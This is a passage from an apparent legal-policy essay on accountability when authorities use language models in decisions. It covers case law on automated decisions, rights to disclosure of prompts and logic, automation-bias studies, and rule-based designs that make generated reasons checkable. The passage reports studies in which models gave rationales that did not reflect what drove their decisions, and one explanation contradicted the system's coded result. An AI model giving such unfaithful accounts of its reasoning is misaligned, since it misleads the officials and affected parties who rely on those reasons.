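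The ruling also indicates when a court may ask how a decision-maker used AI, even though deliberations are normally secret. If a decision cites nonexistent sources or shows other signs of generated text, a court may be justified in lifting that secrecy and requiring an explanation. The explanation can include the prompts, so that the court can judge whether the person made the decision at all.

A test that looks for invented citations will catch careless users more often than people who hand over the whole decision. An arbitrator could let a model decide and still pass, either by checking its citations or because the model cited only real cases. As models invent fewer sources, courts that rely on this test will have less reason to ask whether the arbitrator made the decision.

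### An automated letter, a credit score and Germany's limits

If a decision requires human thought, a public body may be able to disown a letter that a computer produced, as happened in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). An Australian who owed tax received a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, described as including interest. He paid, but the tax office later demanded further interest, explaining that an officer had entered information into a template system and had not seen the letter before it went out.

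Two of the three judges on the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. In their view, a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it. The taxpayer had a letter, but no officer had concluded that he should be let off the interest, so there was no decision to bind the tax office.

Justice Kerr dissented. He noted that government bodies already use automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and thought the legal concept of a decision had to adapt. He reasoned that officials had set up the process that produced the letter, and that an ordinary reader would take the letter as a decision. If a public body could later deny having made a decision by describing its internal process, he thought, nobody could safely rely on its letters.

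The dissent is more persuasive for someone in the taxpayer's position. Suppose the authority's system automatically sends the admissions firm a letter confirming that its program is exempt, and the firm signs contracts with 12 universities. On the majority's view, the authority could later argue that it had never made a decision. The requirement of human thought protected the losing party in Quebec, but in *Pintarich* it protected the public body that had made the mistake. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as the responsible official's own.

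EU data protection law takes almost the opposite approach. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decision.

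In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even if a human acts afterwards. Otherwise neither company would be fully accountable, because SCHUFA, which produced the score, could say it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain the score. Under *Pintarich*, by contrast, an automated letter might not count as a decision because no human thought was behind it.

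*SCHUFA* would not help the admissions firm against the authority, because Article 22 protects natural persons, but it could help rejected applicants. If the firm runs the program as an online service and universities nearly always reject applicants with low scores, the scoring may be an automated decision under Article 22, even though an admissions officer signs each letter. The Court did not say how often a user must follow a score to draw strongly on it. The referring court had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application from people with poor scores.

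Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement. An automated parking fine could meet the second condition, but an order in which the authority chooses how a firm must correct its product would probably fail it.

Classification under Article 6 is less clear. German courts normally check for themselves whether an authority has applied a vague legal term correctly, so vagueness alone does not give the authority a margin of judgement. The authority would still need a law allowing it to automate the act. The section also covers only acts without human involvement, so an authority has an incentive to add an official who clicks "approve". It would be odd for that click to make a legal difference if the official never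 reads the file.

### Whether an official can delegate thinking

In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, the law professor Pasquale (2025) argues that thinking about a case is part of the official's duty and cannot be handed to a machine. His main example is a plan in Nevada to have a Google AI service draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each recommendation and sign or revise it. If the referee disagreed with the recommendation, the department would investigate the discrepancy.

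That last step is a reasonable way to find faults in the software, but it also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. A careless signature could have lasting consequences, because a Nevada court cannot replace the referee's judgement with its own, according to a report that Pasquale quotes.

Supporters of such systems compare the model to a law clerk who writes memos for a judge. Pasquale rejects the comparison because a clerk has some experience of the world. He also repeats his and Malgieri's objection that a model only predicts words.

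His legal argument is stronger, because it would hold even if the model reasoned perfectly. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), an Australian minister had to consider representations about land that some Aboriginal women held sacred, but he relied on a summary. The Federal Court held that he had to apply his own mind to what the women had said. Others could help him find out the facts and arguments, but he had to assess their worth himself.

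Pasquale does not demand this for every case. He accepts automation for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as issuing a fishing licence or ticketing a driver filmed passing a red light, provided that people can appeal to a human reasonably soon. He also does not expect a minister to read every page of a 700-page submission. For the admissions program, his view would allow a model to summarise the annexes but require an official to read the firm's central argument that the flag is only advisory.

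Pasquale reports that another law professor, Adam Samaha, defends some rubber-stamping as a sensible way to get good decisions at a tolerable cost, or as the best available response to legal constraints and an excessive workload. A busy minister often signs off on a file that a specialist has spent a week on, and ten minutes of second-guessing by the minister might make the decision worse.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Let $e$ be the share of labels that a model gets wrong, $c$ the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and $w$ the share of right labels that reviewers change to wrong ones. Review makes the labels more accurate only if

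$$e \times c > (1 - e) \times w$$

Suppose a model mislabels 50 of 1,000 files, and reviewers correct 40% of the wrong labels but also change 4% of the right labels to wrong ones. They correct 20 labels and introduce 38 errors, so the authority would have made fewer errors by adopting every label unchanged. If the model mislabels 200 files, the same reviewers correct 80 labels and introduce 32 errors, so the review is worthwhile. A more accurate model leaves fewer errors to correct and more right labels that reviewers could change by mistake, so they must be more careful to improve on it.

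But the argument depends on knowing that the recommendations are good. Nobody in the humanities case had measured how often ChatGPT's labels were right, and nobody could have without a definition of DEI. The arithmetic also leaves out everything except whether labels are right or wrong, including the admissions firm's right to be heard before the authority issues an order. That right does little for the firm if no official considers its reply, however accurate the model is on average.

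Pasquale's claim therefore seems too broad if it means that an official must personally do all the thinking. *Carltona* and *Morgan* allow officials to divide the work, and a model can do much of the sifting. The claim is convincing for the points the parties dispute. Someone with the power to decide should form a view on those points, at least when an order goes against a firm that has contested them.

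Samaha also doubts that anyone could enforce such a duty. He considers "thoughtfulness audits", which would check whether officials had really thought about their decisions, but objects that rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify and that audits cost money. In addition, those who want audits may lack the power to impose them.

It is sometimes easier to verify whether an official considered a case. In *Carrascalao* (2017), which involved 700 pages of submissions, the evidence showed that an Australian immigration minister had spent at most 43 minutes in total on two men's cases before cancelling their visas. The Full Federal Court inferred that he could not have given the cases the consideration the law required. A Nevada referee who took five minutes might face the same argument, although a short draft on a simple claim takes less time to check than hundreds of pages.

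### How often reviewers catch a model's mistakes

Even an official who sincerely tries to check a draft may miss its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained to use AI critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others.

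Experience helps people resist a model's wrong suggestions, but only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans alongside a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. An official handling one of the first cases under Article 6 would probably be closer to the inexperienced group, because nobody will have classified many systems by then.

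Officials may be no more likely to defer to software than to people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants, 1,345 of them civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a recommendation from an algorithm than one from a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually wary.

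Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to choose between options, as an official does when picking a label. Where people were better than the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone, which fits the arithmetic above.

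None of these experiments had officials check a generated legal text, and most of the AI systems in them are old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot because the text around them is better. The closest evidence on classification is the appliedAI Institute's study of German startups. Its reviewers corrected about one label in ten but found no high-risk startup that the models had missed.

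An authority that reviews only the files a model flags can correct false alarms but cannot catch the high-risk systems the model misses. In the earlier example of 1,000 products, the model flagged 147 and missed 12 high-risk systems among the other 853, so officials would never see the files for those 12.

A reviewer also needs the power to change the result. McDonald noticed from the spreadsheet alone that some rationales did not support cancelling the grants. He raised the problem before the letters went out, but Fox and Cavanaugh overruled him. When lawyers later showed him individual entries, he readily explained what was wrong with several, including one that treated a project to digitise old books with movable flaps as DEI.

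## What must be disclosed about the tool behind a decision

An order that labels the admissions program high-risk will give grounds, but it may not mention that a language model chose the label or drafted the text. The termination letters in the humanities grants case did not mention ChatGPT, and in Quebec the court had a reason to ask about AI use only because some citations were invented. A firm that receives an order citing only real sources has no such clue, so it needs a right to find out how the authority used the tool.

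Courts have ruled on similar requests about older software, most of which applied formulas or fixed rules. The rulings differ on how much the challenger may see and on whether a software company's secrets can block access.

### The procedure actually applied

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The agency later told her that it had weighted some of her socio-demographic data equally. But the information it gave her, including a score, showed very good credit standing.

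In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the applicant relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people subject to the automated decisions covered by Article 22 to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union read this as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The Court reasoned that people can't effectively contest an automated decision without understanding what led to it. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

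The words "actually applied" make this right stricter than the ordinary duty to give reasons. Courts rarely ask whether an official's stated grounds were the real ones, but Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how the real profile was produced and why it differed from the one it had shown her. If a language model made a decision covered by Article 22, its own rationale would not meet this standard without evidence that it reflected how the model reached the decision.

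German courts have had to apply the ruling to SCHUFA, the credit agency whose scores count as automated decisions if lenders rely heavily on them. Janal (2026) accuses the courts of following a "principle of ineffectiveness" in the title of *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, a play on the rule that national courts must make EU rights effective. The Federal Court of Justice then ruled in October 2026 that SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026). The court sent four cases back to Dresden and named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

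A user of a language model would struggle to comply with such an order, because the model does not give each type of data a fixed weight. The effect of the word "flag" on the label depends on the rest of the file. The user could change one fact and re-run the model, which fits the Court's suggestion about different data, but the result would hold only for that file.

### Software used by public authorities

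The Dutch case concerned AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen from projects such as livestock farms will settle on protected nature areas. Opponents of several permits complained that they could not check its results. In 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, held that the authorities had to fully and promptly disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind the calculations, without being asked. Otherwise the program would be a black box, and the permits' opponents would be at a disadvantage in court.

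The Dutch Council of State limited this duty in 2018, as *Case 2* (Zußner and Wang, 2026) explains. In the study, scholars from 11 legal systems apply their law to an invented case in which an authority refuses a kiosk licence on the advice of an AI program. Under Dutch law, the authority must disclose the data entered for the particular decision. It must provide standard data, such as the complete dataset, only if the challenger asks in time and needs it for the appeal. For the admissions program, the product file and the prompt would count as data entered for the decision, and the authority's collection of legal texts would probably count as standard data.

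The Italian cases began with software that the education ministry used to assign teachers to schools. It sent some teachers to distant provinces despite their preferences, and they could not find out why. In April 2019 the Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted that authorities may use such software but held that its rules must be fully knowable. It reasoned that a rule written as a formula is still an administrative rule, so the people affected must be able to understand it and judges must be able to review it. In December 2019 the court added that a company supplying software for official decisions accepts the transparency this involves, and so cannot rely on confidentiality.

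A lower court in Rome had gone further in 2017, ruling against the authority for withholding its algorithm's source code even though it had described the algorithm. The court treated the code as an administrative document that the affected party could obtain.

Spain's courts took longer to reach a similar result. The foundation Civio asked for the code of Bosco, a program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on electricity. Two courts refused, for reasons including intellectual property and the risk that hackers would exploit the code. The Supreme Court overruled them in September 2025 and gave Civio access.

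According to Zußner and Wang, France's administrative code requires any individual decision based on algorithmic processing to include a statement of that fact. On request, the authority must explain how far the processing contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, the parameters and their weighting, and which operations the program performed. The code counts private companies as members of the public, so the admissions firm could probably use this rule against a French authority. The authority might reply that an official made the decision and a model only drafted it.

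### Houston and Loomis

In *Houston Federation of Teachers* (2017), a school district used a program called EVAAS to score teachers from their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low scores. The software company SAS kept the method secret, and the district did not check the scores itself. The district also could not easily correct a mistake, because changing one teacher's score could change everyone else's.

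The teachers argued that this breached due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. A federal court in Texas let the claim go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to check scores that could lead to their dismissal. The court did not order SAS to reveal its method. It reasoned that if secrecy made the scores impossible to challenge, the remedy was for the district to stop using them in dismissal decisions. The parties settled before trial.

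*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. A Wisconsin judge referred to Eric Loomis's high scores when sentencing him to prison. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy, because the developer treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because Loomis could check the criminal history and questionnaire answers behind the scores, and because the judge had independent reasons for the sentence. But the court required warnings about the tool's limits and said that a score must not be decisive.

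The outcomes conflict less than they seem to. A score alone could end a teacher's job, but Loomis's score was only one consideration in his sentence, and neither court made a company disclose its method. A US agency that used a language model to classify a product would therefore cite *Loomis* and argue that an official had independent grounds for the decision. This defence works only if the official did form their own view. Even *Loomis* supports letting the firm whose product was classified see the model's inputs, since the court relied on Loomis's ability to check the inputs to his score.

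### Why most of this reaches companies only by analogy

In the running example, the admissions program assesses people, and the authority's language model assesses the program. A rejected applicant may have GDPR rights concerning the program, but the firm usually has none concerning the language model, because Articles 15 and 22 protect natural persons and a product file is mostly not personal data. A self-employed developer who trades under their own name might have a stronger claim. The limits of Article 22 are still disputed even for consumers. Westphal (2025) reports in *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring* that another Austrian case, on risk scoring by online retailers, has been sent to the Court of Justice.

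Due process protects companies in the United States only if the government threatens their liberty or property. An order to take a product off the market would probably meet that test, but a risk label in an agency's internal inventory would not.

The Dutch and Italian rulings fit better because they rest on general administrative law. *Glencore* (2019) is also a closer EU precedent than *Dun & Bradstreet*. A Hungarian tax authority had assessed a company partly on evidence from proceedings against its suppliers. The Court of Justice held that the company must be able to see the evidence the authority intends to rely on, and documents that could help its defence, unless a public interest justifies withholding them. That principle should apply to a market surveillance authority too. It is less clear whether a prompt or a model's output counts as evidence.

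Article 86 of the AI Act entitles a person affected by a decision to an explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the decision's main elements. The firm wants this information, but Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) points out that the right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects. Annex III does not list software that helps regulators classify products. Article 86 therefore entitles the rejected applicant to an explanation from the university if the admissions program is high-risk, but does not entitle the firm to an explanation of the model that applied the label. The EU chapter in Zußner and Wang raises the same doubt about the kiosk licence.

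A Bulgarian court has asked the Court of Justice about the scope of Article 86. The telecoms company Yettel was suing a customer over unpaid bills, and he objected that an automated system had calculated them. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions, including whether a customer may learn which algorithm produced an invoice. The Bulgarian court also asks whether it can demand "the black box data, the source code and the algorithm".

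The case is poorly suited to settling those questions. Billing software that applies a price list may not be an AI system, and Annex III does not list it. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, wrote in May that neither this case nor a second Bulgarian one could yet succeed under Article 86. That article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and it can have little effect before the classification rules apply in December 2027. In *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a further request in the Yettel dispute as manifestly inadmissible for lack of information. I found no ruling on the original 17 questions.

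The second Bulgarian case may matter more to the admissions firm if the firm goes to court. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* describes a dispute between two insurers in which a court-appointed expert used software to prepare a report. The Bulgarian court asks whether such software is high-risk and whether the expert must give "a full account of the algorithm". EU Law Radar argues that requiring a full account would make proprietary software practically unusable in court, but that without this requirement, how much anyone can explain would depend on the software licence. The firm's own expert might face the same question after using a commercial model to test the authority's model.

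### The record a language model leaves

A scoring program leaves inputs, a formula and a score. A language model can leave much more.

| Item | What it could tell the admissions firm |
|---|---|
| Prompt, including standing instructions | Whether the official included the firm's reply, suggested a label or asked for the label before the reasons |
| Retrieved texts | Whether the model had the current law and the relevant guidelines |
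| Exact model version | Whether the authority used a different model for a rival's product |
| Settings | How much randomness the authority allowed, and how long the model could reason |
| Raw outputs | Which grounds the official added, changed or removed |
| Rejected drafts | Whether the model first answered "not high-risk", and how often the official tried again |

For most challengers, the prompt will probably be the most useful item. Suppose the authority concludes in its order that the "weak transcript" flag influences admissions officers, but the prompt shows that the official left out the firm's evidence that officers see the flag only after making a decision. The firm can then argue that the authority ignored its reply, without proving anything about how the model works.

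Caputo proposes a dossier on the model itself, but a dossier of that kind cannot reveal what an official typed on a particular afternoon.

### Evidence or protected deliberation

US courts review agency action on the whole record. In *Thompson v. Department of Labor* (1989), a federal appeals court took this to include everything the decision-makers considered "directly or indirectly". A model's summary of the product file and the texts the model retrieved both seem to meet that description. An official who read only the summary still considered the file indirectly.

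Agencies can rely on the deliberative process privilege, which protects opinions and drafts that officials exchange before a decision. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court applied it even to drafts that turned out to contain the last opinion the agency gave on a proposal. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that deliberative documents are not normally part of the administrative record. An agency could argue that prompts and outputs are deliberative too, because a prompt is like a note to a colleague and an output is like a junior lawyer's draft.

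The privilege exists so that people speak frankly. The prospect of disclosure does not make a model's output less candid, but it may make officials more guarded. An official who expects the firm to read every prompt may stop asking a model for the weakest point in a draft order, which is one of the better uses of a model. That is a good reason to protect some prompts, but it does not justify withholding the documents the official pasted in, since the privilege generally does not cover purely factual material.

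The hardest question is whether rejected drafts must be disclosed. If an official asks for a draft, dislikes its tone and asks for another, the drafts look like ordinary deliberation. If the official submits the same file ten times and the model answers "not high-risk" nine times, the ten outputs are more like repeated laboratory tests. They measure how reliable the tool was for this product, and a regulator could not fairly report only the result that suited it. A US court today would probably treat all ten as drafts unless the firm had evidence of bad faith, which is difficult to gather without seeing the outputs.

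EU law makes a similar division. Prompts may well count as internal documents, which the AI Office can withhold from firms. A firm or a journalist could instead use the EU's public access rules, which cover existing documents. The Commission can refuse to release internal opinions if disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making, but it must explain how. Zußner and Wang cite a reply to the European Ombudsman in which the Commission accepts that these access rules apply to AI tools it develops or uses. The Commission also says it does not publish information about exploratory tools by default.

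A right to existing documents is of little use if the authority deletes its chats. In May 2025, the General Court held that the Commission had to give a credible explanation of why it could not find text messages between its president and the head of Pfizer, and could not simply say it had none. In the United Kingdom, *New Scientist* obtained the technology secretary's ChatGPT exchanges in 2025 through a freedom of information request, so at least one government has treated prompts as official records.

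People who complain to a regulator may face stricter limits on access. *Bavaria's data watchdog faces November 5 EU ruling on access requests* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Bavarian law that bars all access to the data protection authority's files. An administrative court in Ansbach considers the ban disproportionate and has referred it to the Court of Justice.

### Whose secrets are at stake

In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The German ruling on SCHUFA also rules out a blanket claim of secrecy. The Italian approach is simpler, since a supplier accepts disclosure by taking the work, but it may deter suppliers. Under the Houston approach, the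 supplier keeps its secret, but the authority may lose the use of the tool.

Showing the material only to a judge protects the supplier but leaves the challenger unable to answer it. According to the UK chapter in Zußner and Wang, a court would probably hear from the software company before ordering disclosure and might hold part of the case in private, but excluding the challenger would raise fundamental questions about access to justice.

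For a language model, the most useful items to disclose are often the prompt, the product file and the retrieved law. None of these is the developer's secret, because the authority wrote the prompt, the product file belongs to the firm, and the law is public. A vendor that sells a ready-made classification assistant may claim secrecy for its standing instructions. Those instructions deserve less protection than the model's weights because they may contain the legal test that the authority applied. An instruction such as "treat any flag as material influence" is in effect a rule, and a firm should be able to dispute it.

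Authorities may also fear that firms will tailor their files to a published prompt, which is a reasonable concern because the provider controls the product description. But a prompt that follows Article 6 reveals little, because Article 6 is already public. If rewording the description can change the label without any change to the product, the tool is flawed, and keeping the prompt secret will not fix it. Authorities have a stronger reason to withhold a rival's product file, since it may contain trade secrets and the firm will seldom need more from it than the label and the main reasons.

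### Why code and weights explain so little

With a scoring formula, disclosure can settle the matter. Suppose an authority used this one and labelled every product with a score of 60 or more high-risk:

$$\text{score} = 50r + 30a - 20h$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the program ranks applicants, $a$ is 1 if an admissions officer sees the output, and $h$ is 1 if a person has already completed the assessment. Each is otherwise 0. The admissions program ranks applicants and shows officers the result, so it scores 80. The firm can check the sum and see that removing the ranking would lower the score to 30.

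A lawyer can also find a legal error by reading the formula. For example, if a program ranks applicants but no officer sees its output, it scores 50 and is not labeled high-risk, despite the rule on profiling.

A language model's code contains nothing comparable. It sets out the arithmetic for turning one list of numbers into another, and that arithmetic is the same whether the prompt asks for a recipe or a classification. What the model has learned is in its weights. Mistral Small 3, the model behind RTR's chatbot, has about 24 billion of them. Anyone can download them for free, but there are too many for a person to read, and none of them can be read as a rule on profiling. The German chapter in Zußner and Wang concludes that source code is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for adequate reasons, and this applies even more strongly to weights.

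Bosco checks conditions set out in law, so a programmer can compare its code with the law and find a condition that is missing or coded incorrectly. When a language model makes the classification, the closest equivalent to that code is the prompt.

The firm's expert could repeat the classification with the company's name changed, using the same weights, prompt, retrieved texts and settings. The expert could do this through the authority's account without receiving the weights. Tracing the model's internal steps does require access to the weights, but is rarely practical. A court could therefore often give the firm what it needs by ordering supervised access to the tool, without making the developer disclose its secrets. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, this works only while the developer keeps the old version available, and the developer may withdraw it before the lawsuit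 ends.

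## Ways to make generated reasons checkable

Most firms will never test a generated rationale if doing so requires hiring an expert to re-run the model. A better-designed tool produces reasons that a reader can check against the file and the law without running the model. The most thorough way to do this is to have written rules determine the label and use the language model only to read the file and write the reasons.

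### Deriving the label from written rules

In this design, a language model reads the product file and fills in a list of facts, each with a pointer to the supporting passage. A conventional program applies the legal rules to those facts and computes the label. A language model or a template then turns the computation into prose. TERE4AI, the tool that labelled the CV ranker and the medical scanning product, derives its labels roughly this way.

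For software outside regulated products, Article 6 fits on one line:

$$H = L \land \big(P \lor \lnot(C_1 \lor C_2 \lor C_3 \lor C_4)\big)$$

Here $H$ means that the system is high-risk, $L$ that its use is on the Annex III list, $P$ that it profiles people, and $C_1$ to $C_4$ that it meets each of the four conditions for the exemption. The symbols $\land$, $\lor$ and $\lnot$ mean "and", "or" and "not". For the admissions program, the model would record $L$ as true, citing page 2 of the manual, and $P$ as true, citing page 14, which describes the ranking. $H$ is then true whatever the other values are. The order can give the ranking of applicants as the reason the program is high-risk. That reason did determine the label, because the formula uses only these variables, and the firm's name is not among them.

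Article 6 has a rule, an exception and an exception to that exception, and language models have made errors on rules with this structure. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on such rules, including an invented law on certifying spacecraft. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 spacecraft scenarios right. The researchers ran the seven failures ten more times each, and it got none of the 70 right, although most of these errors had disappeared by April. The rule engine made by their company, Aethis, matched the answer key every time, which was expected because the key followed the same formal rules. Better evidence for the engine is that it also beat three leading models on 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks.

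### VERDICT

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, the study that found unfaithful rationales in ordinary clinical-trial matchers, also presents an alternative called VERDICT. It works as follows:

1. A language model translates the trial's entry criteria into a logical formula and links each condition to its source text.
2. The model looks for each condition in the patient's record. It marks the value as observed, imputed (filled in under a written policy on missing data) or unresolved.
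3. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, derives the decision.
4. The solver lists the assumptions behind the decision and finds the smallest change that would reverse it.
5. A language model puts the result into words for the doctor.

VERDICT was a little more accurate than the systems it was compared with. With GPT-4.1, its F1 score on the first collection of patients and trials was 0.900, compared with 0.884 for the best system that used the same model without a solver. With GPT-5-mini, the scores on the second collection were 0.828 and 0.776.

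VERDICT did much better at giving reasons that affected the decision. PivotalFlipRate measures the share of decisions that change once the stated obstacles are removed. For patients whom ordinary matchers had rejected, it was only 27% to 65%, depending on the system. VERDICT would score 100% by construction, but only if the model has translated the criteria and the edited record correctly. In a small test, one clinician who compared anonymous rationales preferred VERDICT's in 13 of 16 cases against one rival and in 11 of 16 against another.

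VERDICT's errors are relevant to Article 6. With GPT-5-mini, VERDICT gave a different answer from the official one in 59 of 363 cases. Ten of these disagreements came from misreading the text, and 31 came from information missing from the record, which VERDICT filled in differently from the official judges.

Product files have gaps too, and how a tool treats them is a legal question. When a fact is unresolved, VERDICT accepts a patient if some possible value would satisfy the criteria, and it lists what it assumed. That suits a trial, where a doctor can order another test, but it would be wrong for the exemption, because the provider bears the burden of proof. Suppose the admissions firm removes the ranking, but its file does not say when officers see the "weak transcript" flag. The solver could assume that they see it only after deciding, and exempt the program. An authority should instead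 program the tool to grant the exemption only if it applies however the gaps are filled. A lawyer can check the code to see which rule it uses, whereas a language model writing freely may choose one without saying so.

### Checking explanations that someone else wrote

A solver can also test an explanation without making the decision. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) does this for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. ("Neuro-symbolic" systems combine a neural network, such as a language model, with explicit logic.) The paper uses OpenAI's o1 to translate the eligibility regulations into logical rules, each tagged with its source, and then to translate the agency's explanation in each case. If the rules, the facts, the explanation and the outcome cannot all be true together, the solver reports a contradiction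 and identifies the provisions involved.

In one case, a county had ended a man's benefits because his income was too high for a one-person household. His recorded income was $2,678.41 a month, and the researchers used a limit of $2,082. The solver found the explanation consistent. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the explanation the same, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the correct regulation.

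They repeated this with 50 appeal cases, each paired with a version whose outcome they had reversed. The system judged about 98% of them correctly. It was worse at identifying the provisions behind a contradiction, with F1 scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

The reversed cases were easy to catch, though, because they contained obvious contradictions, such as a letter saying that your income is too high and you therefore qualify. A bad notice is more likely to apply last year's limit or overlook a deduction, and the experiment did not include such errors. The same model also translated the law and the explanations, so if it misread a term the same way in both, the solver would not detect the error.

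The method is still useful because it works no matter who wrote the explanation. A market surveillance authority could apply it to its own draft orders and to firms' files. If the admissions firm claims the exemption on page 3 and describes the ranking on page 40, the solver should find the contradiction even if an official misses it.

### What written rules leave open

Rules can be wrong, as an attempt to code the AI Act itself shows. In *T-Norm Operators for EU AI Act Compliance Classification*, Laabs (2026) wrote 14 rules and applied them to 1,035 short descriptions of AI systems. Each condition in a rule had a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the rule applied if the combined score exceeded 0.5. Accuracy was between 78.5% and 84.5%, depending on the method of combining scores. Laabs supplied both the scores and the correct labels, so these figures are weak evidence of accuracy on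 real files.

One of his examples is software that watches students during exams. The scores were 0.92 for an educational context, 0.58 for determining access and 0.63 for affecting someone's path in life. He combined them in three ways:

$$\min(0.92,\,0.58,\,0.63) = 0.58 \qquad 0.92 \times 0.58 \times 0.63 \approx 0.34 \qquad 0.92 + 0.58 + 0.63 - 2 = 0.13$$

Only the minimum gives the right label, high-risk. But Annex III expressly lists software that monitors students for prohibited behaviour during tests, so the arithmetic was unnecessary. Laabs's rule for employment has a similar fault, because it requires an "automated decision", which Annex III does not require for recruitment software. Laabs blames most of the errors on incomplete rules, but this extra condition is a more accurate explanation. He notes that many of the missed systems scored low on automated decisions because a person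 was involved.

This still shows an advantage of written rules. A lawyer can find the extra condition in a minute by reading the rule, while finding the same error in a language model could take hundreds of test cases.

Terms like "materially influences" are harder because no rule settles them in advance. In *Machina Pauliana*, Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026) studied a comparable problem in Dutch insolvency law, which lets an administrator undo certain transactions that harmed creditors. They wrote the rules by hand with help from a practitioner and a legal scholar. Language models used similar judgments retrieved from a database to decide the open questions, such as whether the debtor should have known that creditors would be harmed.

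On ten mostly difficult cases, the system reached the court's result in six or seven, depending on the model. It was worst at determining what people knew, where no model had an F1 score above 0.25. Retrieving judgments added citations to the explanations but made no clear difference to accuracy. In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini cited the same bankruptcy ruling for opposite conclusions, and models could do the same with an example from the Commission's guidelines.

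Boven and colleagues also found an explanation that contradicted the system's logic. A Mistral model wrote that a transaction in 2005 fell within a year of a bankruptcy in 2009. The coded rule compared the dates and rejected the claim, but the explanation did not change. An authority should therefore generate the reasons only after the rules have run, and discard any the model wrote earlier.

Leonelli would replace yes-or-no rules with a network of probabilities that experts draw up in advance, so that the result reflects any doubt about the facts. A firm could then dispute a particular variable or link. He concedes that translating ordinary text into the network's variables is unsolved, and he has not built the system.

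### Checking every source and quotation

Caputo recommends that generated explanations cite specific evidence and that agencies check the citations against the record. He gives no test results, but software can easily do the mechanical part. It can search the file for each quoted sentence, flag any without an exact match, and look up every judgment and article in a database. These checks would have exposed the invented cases in Quebec and Mumbai before anyone signed. They take so little effort that an authority would find it hard to justify omitting them.

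Checking that a quoted passage supports a claim is harder than checking that the passage exists. The flag may be described as "purely advisory" in the admissions firm's brochure, while under the manual officers must read flagged files last. A sentence that quotes only the brochure would still pass a search for the quoted words. A second model can compare each claim with the cited page, but it may also accept the brochure's description, so an official should read the cited pages for any point the firm disputes.

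Checking citations does not catch omissions. The Mumbai tax officer ignored a supplier's reply, and could have done so even in an order whose citations were all correct. The authority should therefore also list every document in the file that the draft doesn't cite. It should not issue the order while the firm's reply is on that list.

### Re-running a case with irrelevant facts changed

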